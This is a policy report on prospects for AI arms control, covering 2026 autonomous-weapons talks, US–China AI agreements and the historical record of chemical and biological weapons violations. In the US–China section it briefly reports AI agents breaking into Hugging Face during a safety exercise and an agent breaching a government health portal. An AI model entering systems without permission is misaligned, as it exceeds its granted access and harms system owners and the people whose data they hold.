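# Enforcing AI arms control: how close to full compliance states and non-state groups can be brought

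## What AI arms control would limit, and what exists so far

Arms control means agreed limits on developing, making, holding or using a weapon, or a technology with military uses. States have agreed to such limits on nuclear missiles, landmines, poison gas and germ weapons. AI arms control would limit either weapons that choose their own targets or the development of AI systems that could do great harm. As of December 2026, no treaty does this. So far, governments have a two-year mandate for experts to work on autonomous weapons, an agreement between the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents, and a few voluntary declarations.

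The value of a real agreement would depend largely on how many of its parties kept to it. Compliance is open to doubt because both states and private groups have broken the bans on chemical and biological weapons.

### Compliance, verification and enforcement

Compliance means keeping to the agreed limits, whether or not anyone checks. Verification means collecting and assessing evidence on whether a party is complying. Enforcement means everything the parties do to prevent, stop or punish violations.

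A hypothetical example shows how compliance, verification and enforcement differ. Suppose that states A and B agree never to train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A has no wish to build anything that large and stays under the limit for five years. A has fully complied, and would have done so without inspections. But B cannot see into A's data centres, so it verifies A's compliance by sending inspectors to count the chips and read the electricity meters. B also sells A advanced chips only while the inspections continue, which is a preventive form of enforcement. Cutting off the chips after finding a training run over the limit would also be enforcement.

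Without inspections, the agreement could collapse even if A complied perfectly, because B might assume A was cheating and start a large run of its own. If inspections were in place but no one was willing to respond to violations, A could keep violating the agreement even after B had solid proof.

Near-total compliance means violations are few and small enough that the agreement still achieves its purpose. In the example, a run 5% over the limit probably doesn't undermine that purpose, but a single run at a hundred times the limit might defeat it.

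A non-state actor is any person or body that is not a government, such as a company, a smuggler or an armed group. Treaties bind states and usually apply to non-state actors only through national law. This matters a good deal for AI because private companies train the most capable models.

### Three things an agreement could limit

The most familiar candidate is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who switches it on may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews, a Turkish news site, explains. Some autonomous weapons use no AI. Autonomy is hard to judge from a weapon's appearance, because two drones of the same build can run different software, with one leaving every strike to a remote pilot and the other picking its own targets. Inspectors who counted drones would therefore learn little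 about who or what decides to fire them. Even after an attack, Anews notes, public information does not always establish how far a human was involved.

An agreement could instead limit large-scale AI development. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through a training run, a long computation in which specialised chips process data and adjust the weights step by step. This processing is called compute, and it is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic.

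A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and might manage 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, ten thousand chips would together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and take about 290 days to reach the limit of 10²⁶ in the example above. A hundred thousand chips would take about 29 days. To tell how large a training run was, an inspector therefore needs to know both how many chips the site holds and how long they ran.

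Limits on training don't restrict access to dangerous models that already exist. After training, a model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Running it, called inference, takes far fewer chips than training. A thief can copy the file, or the developer can publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone may download. Rules on access would require developers to guard certain weights and refuse certain users.

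Companies already do some of this voluntarily. Anthropic, an American developer, withheld its model Mythos from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. In the same article, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a planned protocol with China as a way "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The protocol would limit access to models but leave both governments free to train whatever they liked.

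What a violation looks like depends on which of these objects is limited. A software update could break a limit on autonomous weapons, and copying a single file could break a limit on access. Breaking a limit on large-scale training would take a large building, a lot of electricity and thousands of chips, all of which inspectors could look for.

### Autonomous weapons: two more years of talks

Of these three subjects, autonomous weapons have come closest to a treaty. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN agreement whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto.

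That veto blocked negotiations on binding rules at the Review Conference of December 2021. Most countries wanted to open them, and Russia, the United States, India and Israel did the most to stop them, according to *Killer Robots* (2021) by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. The conference settled for ten days of further discussion in 2022. An American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct also found little support.

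Supporters of a treaty were in a stronger position at the next Review Conference, in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026. The convention's group of governmental experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, though not on whether it should be binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

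Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, formally proposed negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Around 100 states wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, as Cyprus Mail reported in *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

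Russia also raised procedural objections. On the first day, its delegation objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union, which pushed the discussions into informal sessions. It later demanded changes to passages of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons. These details come from HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, an aggregator's account from before the final deal, so they deserve some caution. According to the same account, the United States wanted to spread any negotiations over five years, and France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions.

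The manoeuvring reflects a real disagreement about whether existing law is enough. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons. It obliges armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Some governments think these rules are adequate. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that the rules are hard to follow because the effects of these weapons are hard to predict and limit. It wants a ban on unpredictable systems and on those that target people.

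The parties reached the deal after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Some delegations refused to accept a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so the parties agreed to "develop" one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the deal a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty remained possible, according to another Anews report. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

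The mandate does not restrict any weapon, so there is nothing to check yet. Disputes over procedure at the conference also kept the parties from reviewing how they carry out the protocols already in force.

Supporters could get around the objectors' veto by negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. But at least at first, the treaty would mainly bind states that already want the rules, while Russia, the United States and Israel could stay out.

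### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, hold separate talks. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to open a dialogue on AI between their governments.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. At a summit in Washington the same month, the two presidents agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed the exchange for 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. It is unclear whether the exchange took place.

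The channel commits both governments to very little so far. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither has defined which incidents would call for a message or what the message should contain. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

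He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) getting into computer systems without permission. Recently, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If something similar happened between the United States and China, the side responsible would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack.

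A warning system of this kind limits nothing, so it is arms control only in a loose sense, but it could build habits that a stricter agreement would need. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, listed questions for the November session: what counts as a major risk, which events each side must report and how quickly, and what should follow if one side fails to report. The two governments have not publicly answered the last question, which concerns enforcement.

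Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and afterwards Bessent announced an agreement that sounds much more like a limit on weapons. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but names no limits on military systems, as *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz notes. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

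It would currently be hard to say what counts as a violation. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve the operation as a whole. If approval of the whole operation were enough, an officer could sign off on a plan and then release weapons that pick their own targets, which many states in Geneva want to regulate or ban.

Expectations for anything firmer are low. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, where Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

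### Voluntary accords and declarations

The other 2026 documents concern AI development and access to models, and none is binding. One is the White House's voluntary September accord with leading AI companies.

On 22 September leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, published a joint call for tighter control of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. They want mandatory testing of models before release, and they want companies to let qualified outside experts assess them. They also ask UN members to consider creating an international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. This proposal is closer to a verification system than anything in the French-led declaration or the US–China texts, but states are only being asked to consider it. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore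 were among the signatories, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, so most of the countries that are home to the leading developers are missing.

In a separate effort led by France, President Emmanuel Macron announced a declaration on 9 November whose title translates as the Paris Call for AI Safety. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists six signatory states: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Global News, a Canadian outlet, also counts Japan as an endorser. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI signed too. Bessent joined the video meeting that produced the declaration, but the United States is not among the six states listed.

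The signatories promise independent evaluations of advanced models, early warnings about serious cyber incidents and losses of control, and ways to shut a model down when necessary. They also plan a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format. Outsiders could use it to compare different companies' models, which would be a modest check, but it would hold only non-sensitive information. The French presidency's communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents but expected them to fail because no regulator would follow them up.

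Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he hopes to broker a global agreement on AI during his country's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

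## How states have broken the chemical and biological weapons bans

Two treaties already ban weapons derived from ordinary civilian science. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has its own inspectors, while the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, has none. Governments have broken both, and the treaties' record offers some evidence of how well limits on AI might hold.

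### How the chemical ban works

The CWC forbids its parties to develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they own. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply.

A country that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare its weapons and the places where it made and stored them. OPCW inspectors visit those places, compare what they find with the declaration, and watch the country destroy everything on the list.

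The inspectors also visit civilian industry, because some of the equipment and ingredients used to make pesticides could also be used to make nerve agents. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, while Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which goes into some plastics. Governments must declare the relevant plants every year, along with the activities they expect there in the year ahead, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Inspectors then visit a selection of the plants, and the OPCW's revised budget for 2027 allows for 241 such visits.

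The ban also covers chemicals that are not on the convention's schedules. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon if its owner intends to poison people with it. Chlorine is not listed, because water companies need it, but an air force that drops it on a town violates the convention.

A party that suspects another of a violation can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site on the other's territory. As of 2019, no party had ever demanded one, according to *Compliance and Enforcement*, a review of the main weapons treaties by Revill, Borrie and colleagues for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

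The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) had 193 parties in December 2025, according to *Chemical weapons and security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties. Governments declared a total of roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of these on 7 July 2023. SIPRI ranks the convention among the most successful disarmament treaties, but inspectors could only supervise the destruction of weapons that governments had declared.

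### Syria's hidden weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013. A few weeks earlier, a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, had killed more than 1,000 people, according to US intelligence. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility and blamed rebels. It agreed to hand over its chemical weapons because Russia and the United States pressed it to and Washington and its allies were threatening air strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*.

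Syria declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international operation shipped the chemicals out in 2014 for destruction abroad. Inspectors also confirmed that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed, according to the OPCW's monthly report *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By 2016 the programme appeared to be gone.

OPCW staff doubted Syria's chemical weapons declaration from early on. A special team has been checking it since 2014 and has raised 26 issues that the declaration left unexplained. By March 2026 the team had settled seven. The other 19 may involve large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

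Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons. By January 2026, OPCW investigators had named those responsible in seven cases, according to *Assad's chemical legacy*, published by the Polish site Defence24. The investigators found that government forces had used sarin and chlorine, and that the armed group Islamic State had used mustard agent.

The most recent of these findings concerns Kafr Zeita, a town in western Syria. The investigators concluded that on 1 October 2016 an air force helicopter probably dropped a pressurised cylinder on a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital. The cylinder burst and released chlorine, which injured 35 people the investigators could name and affected dozens more. They published this more than nine years after the attack, when Assad was no longer in power. OPCW members had suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Assad still did not make a full declaration.

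Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. The OPCW had information that more than 100 further sites might have played some part in the programme, about four times as many as Syria had declared. Many may be irrelevant. By March 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and judged that at least four might belong in Syria's declaration.

The Associated Press (2026) reported that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites in Syria in May 2026. Syria's envoy to the OPCW said there were more than 70, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons*, 54 of the munitions were aerial bombs similar to those dropped on the Latamneh area in 2017. In June Syria added the munitions, a production facility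 and two storage facilities to its declaration, and in July it regained its rights in the OPCW.

In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions Syria had destroyed under its supervision since 2014. They were empty casings built to carry chemical agents, as Defence24 points out, so their destruction accounts for none of the missing agents.

The search continues, and in early November an OPCW team identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders have disappeared near Aleppo, and the Syrian army has opened an investigation. France told the UN Security Council that the May discovery was "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of what Assad had hidden, according to UN Geneva (2026). In October the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that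 late payments by members, particularly the United States, might force the organization to cut back core work, including missions to Syria, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

For more than a decade, the inspectors knew that Syria's account had gaps but couldn't find these weapons. They found them after a new government handed over documents and opened sites that Assad had kept closed.

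### Russia's poisonings and the war in Ukraine

Russia declared the largest stockpile of chemical weapons of any country, nearly 40,000 tonnes, and in September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of it. Less than six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. The Skripals survived. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that summer after coming into contact with the same poison.

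Britain says Russian operatives carried out the attack. It also blames Russia for twice poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He survived a Novichok-type agent in 2020, and Britain considers it "highly likely" that the toxin epibatidine killed him in prison in 2024. Britain made these claims in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered to the CWC's members in November 2026. The United States has accepted a European finding on Navalny's death as credible, according to Stricker (2026) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank that favours hard pressure on Russia. She wants the OPCW to inspect suspected Russian weapons sites.

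Russia denies all of these poisonings and says it no longer has chemical weapons. Laboratories can identify a poison more reliably than they can identify who administered it, so the case against Russia depends partly on police work and intelligence from governments hostile to it. OPCW laboratories confirmed which nerve agent was used in the Salisbury attack, but the OPCW did not say who the attackers were.

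An assassination takes a few grams of agent at most. Inspectors who check that thousands of tonnes have gone into incinerators have little chance of noticing if a laboratory keeps, or later makes, such a small amount.

Ukraine accuses Russian troops of using much milder chemicals on the battlefield, the riot control agents, a group of irritants that includes tear gas. The CWC lets police use these agents on crowds but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare. One reason is that soldiers under a gas attack can't tell whether the gas is tear gas or something lethal, and may retaliate with something worse. In November 2026, Ukraine published a national report on the alleged attacks. According to Britain, the OPCW's staff confirmed that the report's methods met OPCW standards. Britain now wants the OPCW to identify those responsible. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of using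 chemical weapons itself.

### A ban without inspectors

The BWC bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Two more countries joined in 2025, making 190 parties, according to SIPRI. The treaty has no equivalent of the OPCW. Revill and colleagues noted that, as of 2019, its support unit had three staff and neither the mandate nor the means to look for violations.

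Leaving verification out of the biological weapons ban seemed less reckless when states negotiated it than it does now. Britain, which proposed the ban, thought verification was technically impossible at the time. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, after concluding they had little military use.

The Soviet Union took formal charge of the Biological Weapons Convention along with the United States and Britain. At about the time it joined, it was building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the programme sat inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that outwardly developed medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and the treaty gave them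 no right to inspect the site.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin confirmed its existence in April 1992, 17 years after the Soviet Union became a party.

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, so for most of its biological programme it was a signatory rather than a full party. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council sent inspectors with far greater powers than any treaty body has. For four years Iraq told them it had done only defensive research.

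The inspectors disproved this story largely by tracing Iraq's imports. They obtained records of foreign companies' sales to Iraq, which showed that it had imported some 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. The Iraqi hospitals it was supposedly for needed only a small fraction of that. Iraq couldn't explain where the rest had gone, and in July 1995 it admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin. A month later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

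These two revelations persuaded many governments that the BWC needed inspectors. From 1995 its parties negotiated a verification protocol. The draft would have required them to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to those sites and allow investigations of suspicious events, all managed by a new organisation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the text, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and that the visits could expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. The talks required consensus, so the rejection ended them.

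The first of these objections was partly right. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a crew can clean it with a few days' warning. But inspectors can find evidence of a violation without catching anyone in the act, as they did with Iraq's growth medium. The protocol's supporters thought that regular declarations and visits would at least leave a violator with more evidence to explain away.

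In 1987, the parties set up an annual exchange of information. It isn't legally binding, and just over 110 of them took part in 2024. North Korea last submitted a form in 1990, stating that it had nothing relevant to report. Russia has consistently written "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research on its forms. These details come from the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers events in 2024.

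In the same report, the American government concludes that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes and are violating the BWC. It says that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and is now renovating an institute near Moscow where Soviet scientists once turned viruses into weapons. It expresses only concerns about China and Iran, saying that Chinese military medical institutions work on toxins with potential weapons uses and that Iran keeps open the option of turning civilian research to weapons. All four governments deny having biological weapons. The American government also concludes that the United States complied with all its own obligations.

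These are one government's judgements, and they have changed over the years. In 2005 the department's list under the BWC also included Cuba and Syria, according to Arms Control Today. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, criticised a later edition for offering little evidence. Washington has been badly wrong before. In the early 1980s it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying "yellow rain", a toxin weapon, over South-East Asia. Independent scientists later argued persuasively that the yellow spots were bee droppings. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. None of this shows that the findings on Russia or North Korea are wrong, but outsiders can't check most of the intelligence behind them.

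### Why the bans failed where they did

The simplest cause is that governments left weapons out of their declarations. Inspectors can weigh the contents of a declared bunker, but they have no list of undeclared ones. This happened in Libya as well as Syria. A new Libyan government declared additional mustard agent and artillery shells after Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011. It also happened in Albania, apparently through neglect. Albania joined the CWC in 1994 but acknowledged its 16 tonnes of mustard agent only in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

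Civilian industry makes weapons programs easier to hide. Biopreparat could pass for a drug developer because it used much of the same equipment. Satellites don't help much, since a suspicious building looks like a legitimate one from above. Revill and colleagues say that remote detection gives less certain results for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear ones. Assad could have given up every nerve agent he had and still carried out the Kafr Zeita attack with chlorine, an industrial gas that no country is going to stop making.

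A state that can hide weapons may still see no reason to use them. Assad had a reason, because he was losing territory in a civil war and might have been killed if he lost. The attack on Kafr Zeita came during an offensive to stop rebels from advancing on the city of Hama. A suspended vote in The Hague mattered little compared with defeat. Desperation doesn't explain Salisbury, though. Russia's government was in no danger in 2018, and if it did order the attack, it presumably expected a tolerable punishment.

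Russia had grounds to expect that, because it has a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council, the only body that can impose sanctions on every country. It also used its veto to protect Assad, blocking the renewal in 2017 of a joint UN–OPCW investigation that had blamed his forces for a sarin attack. As recently as January 2026, its representative told the Council that the OPCW had fabricated evidence against Syria and relied on "mock witnesses", according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Now that Damascus is cooperating, Russia and China both support the steps it has taken, Infobae's *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad* (2026) reports.

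### Counting the violators

How many members have broken these treaties depends on which sources one trusts. The table first lists cases that inspectors, the state itself or its successor government confirmed, then adds accusations. It includes South Africa because the apartheid government ran a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast, in the 1980s. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) summarises the accusations that the United States made against Iran and Myanmar under the CWC in 2022.

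| Basis for counting a state | CWC (193 parties) | BWC (190 parties) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed | Albania, Libya, Syria (1.6%) | Iraq, South Africa, Soviet Union (1.6%) |
| Plus states accused of a violation | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Sudan (3.6% in all) | North Korea (2.1% in all) |
| Plus states under American "concerns" | none added | China, Iran (3.2% in all) |

Even the longest list of violators includes fewer than 4% of members. That figure makes the treaties look more effective than they are, because most members, such as Luxembourg, never had chemical or biological weapons and probably never wanted any, so they give up nothing by complying.

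A more telling comparison is with the states that had chemical weapons to give up. Eight CWC parties have declared stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. Three of them left weapons out of their first declarations. If Britain is right that Russia was behind the Salisbury poisoning, four of the eight have broken the convention in some way, although Albania's lapse was much less serious than Syria's violations.

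The confirmed count is also a lower bound, because it includes only violations that have been exposed. The true number of violators is the known number divided by *d*, the fraction who are ever exposed, which nobody knows. Three known violators of the CWC would mean six in total if half of all violators are exposed, and 15, or about 8% of the membership, if only a fifth are.

There is reason to think it is well below one. Syria's and Libya's hidden stocks came to light after their rulers fell, and Project Coast after apartheid ended. A defector and then the collapse of the state exposed the Soviet programme, and defeat in war exposed Iraq's. Albania, the exception, came forward voluntarily. None of these programmes came fully to light through routine inspection of a government secure in power, so a similar programme in a stable dictatorship could go uncounted for decades. False accusations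 inflate the count, but they affect only the lower rows of the table.

### The case that the treaties largely work

Revill and colleagues read the record much more favourably, concluding that treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "largely work" and that outright violations are rare. In their view, a state usually complies because it benefits. It gets some assurance that its neighbours aren't arming, it earns a reputation for keeping its word, and under the CWC it can trade certain chemicals that members may not trade with outsiders.

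They also object to treating every lapse as cheating. In the CWC's early years, many states filed late or faulty declarations or interpreted a rule differently, and the OPCW sorted most of this out quietly. They distinguish these lapses from deliberate violations of a treaty's core purpose, which are much rarer, but grant that even a few of those can damage trust in the whole treaty.

The case is fairly strong for the CWC. Syria declared under 2% of the world total, and the chemicals that governments verifiably destroyed can no longer be used. The attacks in Salisbury and Kafr Zeita don't change that. But the review dates from 2019, before Navalny's poisoning, the alleged use of irritants in Ukraine and the discovery of Assad's bombs. The number of violations is also a poor measure of the harm they do. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) points out that chemical weapons have killed thousands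 of people since 1993.

The claim is much harder to assess for the BWC, because few known violations could mean either that few states cheat or that nobody can detect the cheating. The Soviet programme ran for most of the treaty's first two decades, and a count of confirmed violators during that time would have left out the Soviet Union.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

AI's expected military value suggests that states would comply less with limits on it than with the chemical and biological weapons bans. Many governments see little military value in chemical weapons, as Erath notes, and the Nixon administration thought the same of biological ones, yet some states cheated anyway. Armies expect much more from autonomous weapons, and governments expect still more from advanced AI, so the reward for cheating would be larger. An old and widespread revulsion against poison also makes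 many governments reluctant to use chemical weapons even when they could, and AI does not provoke that revulsion.

Chlorine is the closest parallel to autonomous weapons. Like chlorine, the drone itself would be legal, and its owner would break the ban only by how they used it. Investigators needed nine years at Kafr Zeita, even though they had a physical attack with a chemical to identify. After a drone strike, the evidence that no human chose the target might consist of software and logs that the attacker holds and could alter or delete.

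Large-scale AI development looks easier to police than biology in one respect. Inspectors caught Iraq by tracing imported growth medium from the seller to the buyer. This method would work better for advanced AI chips, since very few companies can make them and a large training run needs thousands. But a data centre, like a fermenter, looks much the same from outside whether its use is permitted or forbidden.

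Hidden stocks are a worse problem for AI. Syria had to store its bombs somewhere, and the OPCW could watch it destroy them, but a trained model's weights fit on a few hard drives. A government could delete them in front of inspectors and keep a copy, and no inspection could prove that it hadn't. An agreement that required states to give up existing models would therefore rest mostly on trust, while one that limited new training runs would still give inspectors something to count.

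The membership figures for these bans can't be applied to AI. An AI treaty with 190 parties and 98% compliance would be worthless if the other 2% included the United States or China. In a treaty between just those two, a single violator would be half the membership. Each could also veto Security Council sanctions against itself, whereas Assad needed a permanent member to do so for him.

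## Deciding how much compliance is enough

An agreement can survive more cheating when a single violation does less harm. If a few countries keep laying banned landmines, people near those minefields suffer, but the ban still protects people elsewhere. But if one country secretly builds an AI system that gives it power over all its rivals, the other countries' restraint may have achieved nothing.

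Negotiators need to decide how many violations they could tolerate, and how large, before they argue about inspectors and sanctions. Otherwise they can't tell whether a system that catches one violator in three is good enough. Krass's *Verification*, a 1985 book on arms control, starts from the same problem, that governments can't have total certainty and so have to ask how much cheating would matter militarily.

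### The more parties, the likelier a violation

Suppose N states join an agreement and each has a probability *p* of violating it within ten years. If the states decide independently, all comply with probability (1 − *p*)^N, so the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N.

If each of the 193 parties to the chemical weapons ban independently had a 1% chance of violating it over a decade, the chance that all of them would comply is 0.99^193, or about 14%. That leaves an 86% chance of at least one violation. To keep that chance under 5%, each party's chance of violating the ban would have to be about 0.027%, or one in 3,800, which no government could demonstrate about itself or the other 192 parties.

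| Parties | Chance of at least one violation if *p* is 1% | Highest *p* that keeps the chance at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.1% |
| 193 | 86% | 0.027% |

If each of 193 parties had a 1% chance (*p*) of cheating in a given decade, about two would cheat and 99% would comply. That is an excellent record if each violation does limited harm, but a terrible one if a single violation defeats the agreement's purpose.

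*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by the defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre, also concludes that the fewer countries an agreement needs, the better. It argues that Cold War arms control was easier because only two superpowers had to agree. But keeping an agreement small doesn't help if outsiders can build what it bans. For a ban on dangerous AI systems, N is the number of actors able to build such a system, whether or not they have signed.

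The formula simplifies by assuming that all states are equally tempted and that each decides alone. Unequal temptation has little effect on the chance of at least one violation. If ten states each have a 10% chance of violating and the other 183 have none, that chance is 65%, against 63% if all 193 shared the same total risk equally. Unequal temptation does change where inspectors should go, since visits to the 183 would be wasted.

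The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because states react to one another. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Early in the Second World War, for example, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities. In August 1940 German crews strayed off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and both sides abandoned their restraint.

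If *p* is the chance of an unprovoked violation, the formula still gives the chance of a first violation but leaves out the retaliation that follows. The same event, such as a discovery that makes cheating easy, might also tempt all states at once. In the extreme case where all 193 comply or cheat together, the chance of any violation falls from 86% to 1%, but any violation would mean that the whole agreement collapses.

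### What it takes to deter a violator

The value of *p* depends partly on what a state expects to happen if it cheats. Suppose cheating brings a gain G if undetected and a loss P if detected, and the probability of detection is *q*. The expected gain from cheating is then (1 − *q*)G − *q*P. A calculating state complies only if this is negative, which requires *q* to be greater than G/(G + P).

Suppose a state would gain 90 by cheating undetected and lose 10 if caught. The detection probability required to deter it is then 90/(90 + 10), or 90%. At 80%, cheating would still gain the state an average of 0.2 × 90 − 0.8 × 10 = 10, so it would cheat. At 95%, the average would be 4.5 − 9.5 = −5, so it would comply. Raising the penalty from 10 to 90 would lower the required detection probability to 50%, so heavier penalties can make up for weak inspections.

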